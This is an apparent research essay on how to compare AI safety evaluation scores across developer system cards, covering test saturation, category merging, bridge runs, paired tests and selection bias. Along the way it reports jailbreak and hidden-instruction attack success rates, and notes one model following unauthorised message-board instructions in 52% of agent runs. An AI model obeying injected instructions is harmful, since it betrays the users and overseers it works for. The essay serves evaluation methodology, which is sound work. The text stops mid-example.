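A plain average of the eight categories falls by 4.4 points. Other weights could produce anything from a rise of 3.0 points to a fall of 16.4, so the weights could reverse the result, unlike in the comparison by language. But the test would have to be lopsided. If the two categories of illicit behaviour are weighted equally, and the other six share the remaining weight equally, illicit behaviour would need more than about 77% of the total weight for the average to rise. Readers can do this calculation for any card that gives category scores, to see how unusual the weights would have to be to change the conclusion. Choosing weights that match what users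 ask requires data on live traffic.

The "hate" row combines two earlier categories, hate and harassment. OpenAI had made this change by May 2026, two months before the July card, in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. When a merger simply pools the prompts, the merged score is a weighted average of the two old scores, and the weights can be calculated from all three scores if they come from the same version of a model. For example, if a model scored 0.940 on hate, 0.840 on harassment and 0.904 on the merged set, hate would have a weight of 64%.

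This calculation fails if the old sets shared prompts. OpenAI merged the categories to remove overlaps. Suppose each set had 100 prompts, 50 of which were in both, and a model failed on 10 prompts in each set, scoring 90% on both. If all the failures were on shared prompts, the merged set has 10 failures in 150 prompts and a score of 93.3%. If none were, it has 20 failures and a score of 86.7%. Counting duplicates only once can therefore move the merged score above or below both old scores, even though the model's answers are the same.

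Merging categories can also hide where a change occurred. If hate and harassment had equal weight, the 7.7-point fall could reflect a 15.4-point fall in one and no change in the other. The card doesn't report separate results for the two.

When a developer gives each category equal weight, merging or splitting categories changes the weight of whole topics. If Anthropic counted its 15 original topics equally, child grooming and sexualisation together made up 13.3% of the total. After they were merged into one topic out of 16, they would make up 6.25%. Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, which Anthropic split into two sets, would have gone from 6.7% to 12.5%. Both changes would raise the overall score of a model that is weak on child safety and strong on self-harm.

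The size of a category also affects which changes are statistically significant. OpenAI uses McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the conversations where their verdicts differ. The result is significant if one model did better on sufficiently more of those conversations than the other. The 5.1-point fall on sexual content was significant, but the larger fall on hate was not. Either the hate set is smaller, or it has more conversations where the old model did better and more where the new one did. Merging two categories adds cases, which makes a decline they share easier to detect, but it can dilute a decline confined to one of them until it is no longer significant.

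## Comparing scores after test items are retired or replaced

Kitagawa's method requires a rate for every category in both reports. When a developer retires a test, the later report has no rate for that test's prompts, and changing the weights cannot supply one. Someone has to run a model on the prompts that changed, and developers differ in how often they do this and how much they publish.

### Why developers retire tests and what they lose

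A saturated test has almost no room to show improvement. If a model already answers 995 of 1,000 prompts safely, a perfect successor would gain only half a percentage point, which isn't statistically significant. But a worse successor could score much lower, so the test is still worth running to detect regressions, even if there is good reason to stop ranking new models by it.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic called its main single-request tests nearly saturated but kept them because they were "still helpful for identifying clear regressions". It built harder versions to run alongside them.

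Developers have no common threshold for deciding that a test is saturated. Anthropic retired CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because of saturation in September 2026. Three months earlier, it had reported scores of 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. With 1,507 tasks, the gap between the two Mythos models is well within chance, but the test could still separate both from the weaker Opus 4.8.

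A saturated test can sometimes distinguish between models again when results are counted over many attempts instead of one. In Gray Swan's older test of hidden instructions, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of the three models. With 100 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept reporting this test in June for consistency with earlier cards, although its models had been near the ceiling for several releases.

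### The tests that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI replaced its saturated standard set of harmful requests with the Production Benchmarks, which consist of harder and much longer conversations with several rounds of prompts and responses.

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 included both the standard set and the harder one. On the harder set, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content violations to be of low severity. On the standard set, OpenAI discussed only small, statistically insignificant differences between gpt-5-thinking and o3 on personal data.

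A model can improve at judging long, ambiguous conversations while getting worse at refusing blunt one-line requests. This was a reasonable concern with GPT-5 because OpenAI had just changed its safety training. The new method rewarded the model for helping as far as it safely could, rather than teaching it mainly to refuse or comply. Running the standard set on each later model would have shown whether refusals of blunt requests had gotten worse.

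By September 2026, the main results no longer included the standard set. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better "across all safety evaluations", but that covers only the evaluations still in use. Astra probably handles the old requests well, since it does well on harder ones, but OpenAI did not publish the result, so readers have to infer it.

Prompts that are too easy in plain form can still separate models when an attacker adds a jailbreak. For its jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into examples from the standard prompt set, and gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the prompts about nonviolent crime.

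OpenAI also dropped two tests of hidden instructions from the Astra card, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". These were less clearly saturated, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.910 on one of them left plenty of room for improvement. Astra may have made up the difference, but OpenAI published no Astra score for that test.

Scores on the replacement tests are already close to the maximum. The defending model's success rate against indirect attacks by GPT-Red rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Its success rate against direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions reached 99.99%, which OpenAI describes as saturated. If OpenAI replaces these tests too, comparing Astra with its successors will require another bridge run.

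### Common items, linking and the 1986 reading anomaly

School testing agencies regularly replace questions, because questions leak and curricula change. They keep some of the old questions in each new version so that results can be compared. Suppose pupils get 70% of these shared questions right in both years, but their score on the other questions falls from 75% to 65%. The pupils are probably about as able as before, and the new questions are harder. Someone who saw only the total score would conclude that the pupils had got worse.

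Linking uses such information to put two versions on one scale. The simplest statistical model for this, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A harder test lowers everyone's log-odds of a right answer by the same amount, but it doesn't lower everyone's percentage equally. If difficulty rises by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, a pupil who would have scored 50% scores 38%, while one who would have scored 98% scores 96.7%. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score is therefore a poor correction, especially near 100%.

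Comparing scores on test items used in both years can mislead if the conditions around those items change. In 1986, the federal NAEP test appeared to show that reading had fallen sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Beaton and Zwick, 1990) examined whether pupils had really got worse. Many of the reading questions were the same in both years, but NAEP had changed their order, the time allowed and which other subjects were in the same booklet.

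In 1988, NAEP ran a bridge study to measure the effect of the changed procedures. It gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test, each with its original procedures, to randomly equivalent groups of pupils, so any difference between the groups' results had to come from the tests or from chance. The changed procedures explained much of the apparent decline in the 1986 reading scores. NAEP's published long-term trend omits those scores, and the average for 17-year-olds rose only from 289 in 1984 to 290 in 1988.

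Prompts in an AI test don't usually affect one another, because each one starts a new conversation. But the system prompt, the time allowed for reasoning, the available tools and the grader can matter as much as the booklets did. If a developer keeps 500 old prompts but changes these settings, the common items have the same wording, but models answer them under different conditions.

Linking also requires both versions to measure the same thing. In early 2026, Anthropic made its harmless requests harder by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing. The table compares refusal rates in English, the only language in the harder set.

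| Model | Original harmless requests refused | Harder harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The model with the highest refusal rate on the original set has the lowest on the harder one. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed backstory as a sign of bad intent, whereas Opus 4.6 focused on the information requested. The harder set therefore measures how models react to long justifications as well as to sensitive topics. No single adjustment for difficulty could convert scores on one set into scores on the other, so a developer replacing the first set with the second would need to run both.

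### Running both models on both tests

These methods lead to a short procedure for a developer that revises a test:

1. Keep the old model, prompts, grader and settings in working order.
2. Run the old model on the new test, to measure how far the test moved.
3. Run the new model on the old test, to look for regressions.
4. Report the prompts that appear in both versions separately.
5. Compare the models prompt by prompt, with a paired statistical test.

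Anthropic covered the first three steps when it changed a test in which an attacker hides instructions from an AI agent operating a computer. Opus 4.5 had reached a 0% attack success rate on the original version with extended thinking, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker. It then published results for both models against both attackers. These are the rates without extended thinking or extra safeguards:

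| Model | Original attacker, 1 attempt | Original attacker, 200 attempts | Stronger attacker, 1 attempt | Stronger attacker, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 28.6% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 7.14% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 against the original attacker and no worse against the stronger one. But if Anthropic had published only Opus 4.5's result against the original attacker and Opus 4.6's against the stronger one, the attack success rate over 200 attempts would have appeared to triple. Against the stronger attacker, the difference between the models showed at a single attempt but not at 200. Without results for both attackers at both one and 200 attempts, readers could have concluded that Opus 4.6 was much worse, much better or about the same.

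### The 12 harder coding tasks

Reporting the common prompts separately would have helped readers of Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests. In February 2026, Anthropic ran 49 such prompts ten times each. In April, Anthropic added 12 harder ones and tested Opus 4.6 again. The April result has two possible counterparts in the earlier card:

| Card | Safeguards in the prompt | Prompts | Requests that Opus 4.6 refused |
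|---|---|---|---|
| February | None | 49 | 83.20% |
| February | Claude Code system prompt and file reminder | 49 | 99.59% |
| April | Claude Code system prompt only | 61 | 83.31% |

The second row is a better match for the April score than the first, because the April run and the second-row run both used the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also differ in the reminder about malicious files, but that should matter little, because Anthropic found that the reminder gave Opus 4.6 no additional benefit. The like-for-like fall is therefore about 16 points. Comparing the April score with the first row would make it seem that the test had hardly changed.

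The new tasks can explain the entire drop in Opus 4.6's refusal rate. If the model still refused 99.59% of the original prompts and each prompt had equal weight, it must have refused only about 17% of the new ones. This fits Anthropic's explanation that earlier models often failed to refuse the new tasks on creating ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the 61 prompts, of which 49 were original and 12 were new. It refused at least 83% of the new prompts, even if all its failures were on them, so it was almost certainly much better than Opus 4.6 at recognising the new requests. Its refusal rate on the original prompts could be anywhere from 95.9%, if all its failures were on those, to 100%, if they were all on the new ones. Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of the original prompts. A separate score for the original prompts would have shown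 whether the new model had regressed.

### Paired tests

A developer can compare two models prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant. If only the new model failed on *b* prompts and only the old model failed on *c*, the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For small counts, it is better to calculate the exact probability of a split at least this lopsided if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

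Suppose the old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 10. The difference is not significant under a test that treats these as separate samples. But if both models fail on eight of the same prompts, only the new model fails on 2 (*b*) and only the old model fails on 12 (*c*). The formula then gives 7.1, and the exact calculation gives a probability of about 1.3%, so the improvement is significant. If the models fail on entirely different prompts, *b* is 10 and *c* is 20, and the formula gives 3.3, which is not significant.

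Outsiders rarely know how much two models' failures overlap, but they can work out the case that would best support a real improvement. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker breached 28.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts and 7.14% against Opus 4.6. Those rates correspond to four scenarios and one if the test had 14, as later versions did. The evidence would be strongest if Opus 4.5 also failed the one scenario that Opus 4.6 failed, which leaves three that only Opus 4.5 failed. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the apparent improvement could be chance whichever scenarios the attacker breached.

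McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Ten runs of one prompt, or translations of it into seven languages, are not independent, and treating them as separate cases makes a result look more certain than it is. A permutation test can avoid this by keeping all of a prompt's results together. It repeatedly swaps the two models' results for randomly chosen prompts and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed difference.

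Anthropic used such a paired test on a puzzling result in the Claude Fable 5 card. Extra safeguards had lowered the share of successful attacks on Mythos 5 in coding tasks from 0.45% to 0.41%, but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from 8 to 11 out of 40. The increase came from scenarios where successes had gone from 0 to 1 in 200 attempts. The test gave a probability of about 45%, so the safeguards had not measurably made anything worse.

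### What unchanged models reveal about the tests

Readers without access to the prompts can still use developers' published bridge runs. A released model's weights do not normally change, so when its score changes between cards, the most likely causes are the test, the settings and chance. The table shows scores for four Claude models across the February, April, June and September 2026 cards.

| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score | Change in points | Disclosed changes |
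|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, harmful requests | 99.64% (February) | 99.27% (April) | −0.37 | Drugs added, other categories split or merged |
| Opus 4.6, harder harmful requests | 99.18% (February) | 99.19% (April) | +0.01 | Fewer prompts |
| Opus 4.6, malicious coding | 99.59% (February) | 83.31% (April) | −16.28 | 12 harder tasks, no file reminder |
| Mythos Preview, malicious coding | 96.72% (April) | 95.41% (June) | −1.31 | Newer grading model |
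| Sonnet 4.6, harmful requests | 98.53% (April) | 97.71% (June) | −0.82 | New prompts on violence |
| Mythos Preview, harmful requests, thinking on | 97.35% (April) | 95.86% (June) | −1.49 | New prompts on violence |
| Sonnet 4.6, conversations on suicide and self-harm | 76% (April) | 74% (June) | −2 | None specified in June |
| Mythos Preview, conversations on suicide and self-harm | 94% (April) | 70% (June) | −24 | None specified in June |
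| Fable 5, harmful requests, API | 96.94% (June) | 96.94% (September) | 0 | "Routine evaluation updates" |
| Fable 5, harmful requests, claude.ai | 98.51% (June) | 99.54% (September) | +1.03 | "Routine evaluation updates" |

For Mythos Preview on harmful requests, we use the April score with thinking on, because Anthropic stopped including the model's results without thinking in June. The model's published overall score fell from 97.84% to 95.86%, but about half a percentage point of that drop comes from the change in reporting. Anthropic also published cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 between April and June, so there may have been more changes than the June card lists.

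On harmful requests, Mythos Preview lost nearly twice as many points as Sonnet 4.6, but both models' failure rates rose by a factor of about 1.56, from 2.65% to 4.14% for Mythos Preview and from 1.47% to 2.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The Rasch model predicts this pattern when a test becomes harder and failures are rare. Two models are too few to rule out a coincidence.

If the same factor applied to Opus 4.6, its April failure rate of 0.73% would become about 1.1% on the June test, a score of roughly 98.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% in June. The linked estimate therefore suggests that Opus 4.8 was about 1.4 points less safe than Opus 4.6 on these requests, rather than the 2.2 points between their scores in the February and June cards. Running Opus 4.6 on the June prompts would give much better evidence, since the new violence prompts may have affected it differently.

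One conversion factor isn't always enough, as the conversations on suicide and self-harm show. Between April and June, Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 24% to 26%, while Mythos Preview's rose from 6% to 30%, taking it from 18 points ahead to 4 points behind. The margins of error are large, between 7 and 13 points, but the two shifts differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce. A change of grader, conversations or settings may have affected one model far more than the other. Mythos Preview's 94% pass rate in April should not count as firm evidence that it handled these conversations well.

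Fable 5's API score and margin of error were identical in June and September, as were those of Mythos 5. A new run would probably have produced slightly different numbers, so Anthropic may have copied the old ones. On claude.ai, Fable 5's share of harmful responses fell from 1.49% to 0.46% over the same period. The most likely reason is a new system prompt, because Anthropic had warned in June that its claude.ai results were a snapshot and that it updated system prompts separately from models.

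Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on claude.ai in September, almost the same as Fable 5's new score of 99.54%, which Anthropic listed in the same table. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with Fable 5's June score instead would suggest a gain of a full point.

### A well-documented revision

In Anthropic's "rewind-attacker" hacking test, which it revised for the Fable 5.1 card, the attacker is a language model without the usual safety training. The attacker can call the target up to 400 times, and when a safeguard blocks it, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

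Anthropic removed two tasks because they no longer worked in its more secure test environment. This reason is more reassuring than ambiguity or difficulty because it doesn't depend on how well a model did. Anthropic also added seven tasks, reran three older models, and concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. It ran both models on the revised test, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the old scores.

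Comparisons with earlier results are harder. In June, Anthropic described what appears to be an earlier version of this test, in which the attacker completed 5% of tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. Suppose that version had 20 tasks and the attacker completed one against Fable 5. After two tasks were removed and seven added, the attacker could complete anywhere from 0 to 8 of the 25 tasks against the same model, or 0% to 32%. Results for only the tasks in both versions would narrow this range and help separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new environment and cheating detector.

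### Keeping one set fixed

NAEP now avoids some of these difficulties by running two kinds of assessment. Its main tests can change with the curriculum, while a separate long-term trend test keeps its content and procedures as stable as possible. When NAEP revised the long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new formats in the same year.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applied the fixed-set approach to models that accept both images and text. It tested four models, and then a later release from each of the same four families, on the same 726 adversarial prompts, with people rating the harmfulness of the answers. Attack success rates rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell modestly in the Pixtral and Qwen families. Changes in the prompts cannot explain these differences, but changes in how strictly people rated the answers could.

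A fixed test set doesn't include attack methods invented after it was made, and developers may train on its prompts if they become public. A developer could keep a few hundred old prompts secret and run them on every release alongside its newest tests. If the old prompts are saturated, the developer would need only one line in the system card to report that the score had not fallen.

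## Checking tests built from an earlier model's failures

When a test is saturated, developers can build a harder one from prompts that an existing model got wrong. Such a test leaves plenty of room for improvement and concentrates on known problems. But it puts the old model at a disadvantage, because the developer picked each prompt because that model failed on it. The next model will usually score higher even if it is no safer, a bias known here as selection on earlier failures. Running both models on the same prompts solves most of the problems with retired tests, but it doesn't remove this bias.

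### Two equally safe models

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 harmful prompts and each fails on 500. They have 200 of these failures in common, and each fails alone on another 300. Their safe response rates depend on which prompts the developer puts in the test:

| Prompts in the test | Number | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| The old model's failures | 500 | 0% | 60% |
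| The new model's failures | 500 | 60% | 0% |
| Failures of either model | 800 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

A developer that tested only on the old model's failures would report a rise from 0% to 60%. That test includes the 300 prompts on which the new model does better and leaves out the 300 on which it does worse.

McNemar's paired test doesn't correct for building a test set from the old model's failures. In such a set, *b* (the number of prompts that only the new model failed) is always zero, because the set excludes every prompt that the old model passed. With *c* (the number that only the old model failed) at 300, the test statistic is 300, which is highly significant. On all 10,000 prompts, *b* and *c* are both 300 and the statistic is zero.

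The new model's advantage depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If they had 450 failures in common instead of 200, the new model would score only 10% on the old one's failures. A successor that makes different mistakes therefore scores higher on this kind of test than one that makes nearly the same mistakes, even when both are equally safe.

Even an unchanged model can appear to improve, because its answers vary between runs. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on each of 1,250 prompts and never fails on the other 8,750. Each run produces about 500 failures, but only about 200 prompts fail in both of two runs (1,250 × 0.4 × 0.4). On the prompts it failed the first time, the unchanged model would score about 60%, the same as the new model in the table.

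### Regression toward the mean in Chile's schools

Evaluations of programmes for low-scoring schools run into the same problem. *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores* (Chay, McEwan and Urquiola, 2005) examines Chile's 900 Schools Program, which allocated resources according to cutoffs in schools' average scores. A school's average reflects both lasting differences and temporary noise, such as an unusually weak year group. Schools with very low scores are more likely than others to have had bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat, so their scores tend to rise the next time even without help. The paper shows that this regression toward the mean leads conventional methods to overstate the effects of such programmes.

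A hypothetical example shows how large the rebound can be. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points for lasting differences between schools and 4 points for yearly noise. Lasting differences then make up 64/(64 + 16), or 80%, of the variance in scores. If scores are normally distributed, schools that are 15 points below average one year will be, on average, 12 points below the next, a gain of 3 points without any help. If the programme really adds 2 points, a simple before-and-after comparison will put its effect at 5 points.

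Chay and colleagues addressed this with a regression discontinuity design, like the one in the Florida voucher study. In the example, if the cutoff were 15 points below average, schools just above and just below it would all rebound by about 3 points, and the difference in their gains would be the programme's 2-point effect.

The rebound also depends on how noisy the scores are. A school with four times as many pupils would have half as much noise, and its expected gain would shrink from 3 points to about 0.9. Similarly, a model's failure on a prompt that was run only once is weaker evidence of a lasting fault than failure in nine runs out of ten.

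### How OpenAI chose its harder tests

OpenAI replaced its saturated standard set with Production Benchmarks, which it built around cases that its existing models handled less than ideally. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. That warning is about the level of the scores, but choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI does not state which models it used to select the cases.

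According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the test conversations are typically very long and also include undesired behaviour from past models in the earlier turns. The tested model therefore has to recover from replies it may not have written.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much scores can rise on newly selected cases. In October 2025, OpenAI added two categories to the benchmarks, again built around existing models' failures. One covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the August version of its default model with an October update:

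| Category | August version | October version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% | +65.3 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% | +46.9 |
| Plain average of the 11 older categories | 81.0% | 86.4% | +5.4 |

Selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the new and old categories. OpenAI designed the October update to improve responses to people in distress and worked with more than 170 mental health experts, so the model should have improved most in these areas. But OpenAI states that this work cut inadequate responses by 65–80%, while failures on the new tests fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Selection would make the drop on the new tests larger, although the two sets of figures may cover different kinds of conversation.

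The August version itself scored 27.3% and 50.7%. It would have scored zero if OpenAI had taken every case from that version's failures and those failures always repeated. So either many failures did not repeat, many of the cases came from other models, or both.

A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both new categories but better than the August one. This would be expected if selection had given the October version a one-time advantage, because GPT-5.1 Instant would have no such advantage over it. It would also be expected if a specialised update was followed by a more general one.

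OpenAI built a test of gender stereotypes from more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers. The bias scores, where lower is better, were 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, with no statistically meaningful difference. OpenAI didn't choose the prompts based on failures by any of these three models, so the comparison doesn't put any of them at the disadvantage that GPT-4o-mini would have had.

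The other test uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In August 2026, OpenAI reported results on these conversations, on a set of fact-heavy conversations, and on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol cut the factual error rate by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Luna cut it by roughly 30% on the flagged and fact-heavy conversations. If selection had produced much of the improvement, the gain should have been larger on the flagged set, so these results support a real improvement.

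In the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports only on flagged conversations, so readers can't make the same comparison. One of its two measures is whether a model repeats the specific error the user flagged. The model that made the error starts at 100% on this measure if the flags are correct, so almost any other model will look better. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if Sol made few of the flagged errors.

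### The attacks in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI tested Astra against known jailbreaks using a fixed set of prompts generated by models it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Some of Astra's lead on this test comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts, but the results don't show how much.

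Half of the prompts came from the attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. The selection problem remains, because OpenAI had used that attacker against past models too.

The card's other jailbreak test is better evidence. Its attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns, so no model is tested only on attacks designed for another. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. The attackers' strategies came from earlier internal testing, which may have revealed more about older models' weaknesses. That would favor Astra, but much less than a fixed set of attacks on those models would.

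Astra also did better than Sol in an outside test. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, before OpenAI released either model, so neither public release could have influenced which attacks were included. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. However, OpenAI says safeguards were enabled for Astra but does not specify the setting for Sol, so some of the difference may come from the configuration.

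Selection can also happen while a developer is designing a test. OpenAI repeatedly revised its message-board test to elicit improper behaviour by agents, but it does not state which model it used to judge the revisions. In the original results, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's unauthorised instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI used Sol to judge each revision, it would have kept the versions that Sol failed. A similar search using Astra might have produced a different test, on which Astra did worse.

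### Where the newer model did worse

If selection always favoured the newest model, scores on the Production Benchmarks should rise with each release. Between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, they mostly fell. These are the safe response rates that OpenAI published in May 2026 for the Instant version of each model:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
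| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Plain average of all eight categories | 91.1% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 85.7% |

Building a test from an earlier model's failures gives a new model an advantage over that earlier model, but a much smaller advantage, if any, over another model that came after the test. OpenAI already had a version of these benchmarks when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant probably both came after most of the cases were collected. Any remaining bias should favour GPT-5.5 Instant, because GPT-5.3 Instant probably has more in common with the older models. Yet GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower in six of the eight categories, and its declines for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. Those two declines are more convincing than gains of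 the same size would have been.

This argument would fail if OpenAI had recently added GPT-5.5 Instant's own failures to the test. Such additions should lower that model's score more than GPT-5.3 Instant's. OpenAI published new scores for both models in its August update. Compared with the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant's plain average rose by 0.6 points and GPT-5.3 Instant's fell by 0.2. But on gore, GPT-5.5 Instant fell by 9.9 points and GPT-5.3 Instant by 5.5. There is little sign, then, that OpenAI added GPT-5.5 Instant's failures after May, except perhaps on gore. The changes in scores since May cannot show what it added before then.

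OpenAI improved GPT-5.5 Instant soon after publishing the May results. In the August table, the May update scored 98.9% on sexual content, compared with 83.6% for the original, and gained 19 points on gore. When a developer concentrates on its worst categories, some of the improvement should be regression toward the mean, as with the Chilean schools, but these gains are probably too large for that to be the main cause.

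The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reversed some of these gains, doing significantly worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and sexual content. The share of safe messages also fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, on self-harm in long simulated conversations, another test that OpenAI built around existing models' failures. These tests can evidently still detect a decline even though their cases were selected from earlier failures.

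### Browser attacks aimed at Opus 4.6

Anthropic's browser test from April 2026 has a much larger difference between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had both reached near-zero attack success rates on an automated test of hidden instructions in web pages. Anthropic then had professional testers look for attacks on Opus 4.6 in more complex environments. Without extra safeguards, 45.81% of their attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 80.41% of the environments. Anthropic ran the same attacks on two other models, with 10 attempts in each of 148 environments:

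| Model | Environments with a successful attack, no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 119 (80.41%) | 11 (7.43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 (55.41%) | 6 (4.05%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 (0.68%) | 0 (0.00%) |

Anthropic cautions that attacks found against Opus 4.6 may not fully show Mythos Preview's own vulnerabilities. The 0.68% measures how well those attacks transfer to Mythos Preview. Testers who spent the same effort attacking Mythos Preview directly might have broken many more environments.

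The testers did not aim their attacks at Sonnet 4.6 either, so its results help show how much the choice of target mattered. Its rate was 25 points below Opus 4.6's, while Mythos Preview's was almost 80 points below. If attacks usually weakened on a new target only as much as they did on Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview would have to be much more robust than both older models. But Sonnet 4.6 may share more weaknesses with Opus 4.6 than Mythos Preview does, so this comparison can't show exactly how much the choice of target helped Mythos Preview.

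Anthropic reported a new set of attacks two months later. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used 129 environments, which Anthropic describes as part of a periodic refresh with stronger attacks. The rates without safeguards and with thinking on were:

| Model | Environments with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 of 129 (76.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 (62.8%) |
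| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 (55.0%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 19 of 129 (14.7%) |

The share of environments in which at least one attack on Mythos Preview succeeded rose from 0.68% to 14.7%. Sonnet 4.6's rate also rose, which suggests that the new test was harder in general. Tests are linked on a log-odds scale, so the comparison here uses odds, and Sonnet 4.6's rose by a factor of 2.5. The same factor would predict successful attacks on Mythos Preview in about two of the 129 environments, but they occurred in 19. Mythos Preview's April rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success, but even a true rate of 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would predict only about 11 or 12.

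The extra failures suggest that the April result made Mythos Preview look more robust than it was. The June results still support a large improvement over Sonnet 4.6, but they are harder to interpret because Anthropic did not state which model the new attacks were developed against. If the testers developed them against Mythos Preview, 14.7% could be a fair estimate of its vulnerability to a direct search, but if they used another model, even that figure may be too low. The same uncertainty affects the comparison with Mythos 5, which did much worse than Mythos Preview despite being newer.

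In the same card, Anthropic explains this problem for a different test. It trained an automated attacker on a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6, then used it to test models against instructions hidden in coding tasks. Anthropic notes in a footnote that this training should make Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate higher, so the rate is not directly comparable with the others. With thinking on, at least one attack succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 4.6 and in 8 against Mythos 5.

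Selection can also make safeguards look better. After the June browser results, Anthropic developed updated safeguards, and with them no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Those environments had already exposed the weakness that the update was meant to fix, so new attacks would test the update better. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that the browser attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 was also 0% across 129 scenarios. Since the number of scenarios is the same, Anthropic seems to have reused the June set. If so, the result doesn't show how well Opus 5 resists newly developed attacks. If the updated safeguards were on, it also reveals little about the model itself.

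### Testing both directions

The easiest check is to run the old model again on its own failures, preferably several times. In the example of the model that fails 40% of the time on 1,250 prompts, it would score about 60% on the rerun, which accounts for the whole apparent gain. If the old model scored 20% on the rerun and the new one scored 60%, chance would explain 20 points of the 60-point gain, leaving 40 points that it doesn't explain.

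Those 40 points could still come from selection. Suppose the old model always fails the same 500 prompts and the new one always fails its own 500, with 200 in common. On a test made of the old model's 500 failures, the old model scores 0% however often the developer reruns it, and the new one scores 60%, although they are equally safe. Rerunning corrects for chance failures but not for building the test from one model's persistent weaknesses.

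A developer can correct for those by running both models on the full pool of prompts and selecting the failures of either. This set keeps the ratio between the models' numbers of failures, because it contains every failure of both. Suppose the old model fails on 500 of 10,000 prompts and the new one on 300, with 120 in common:

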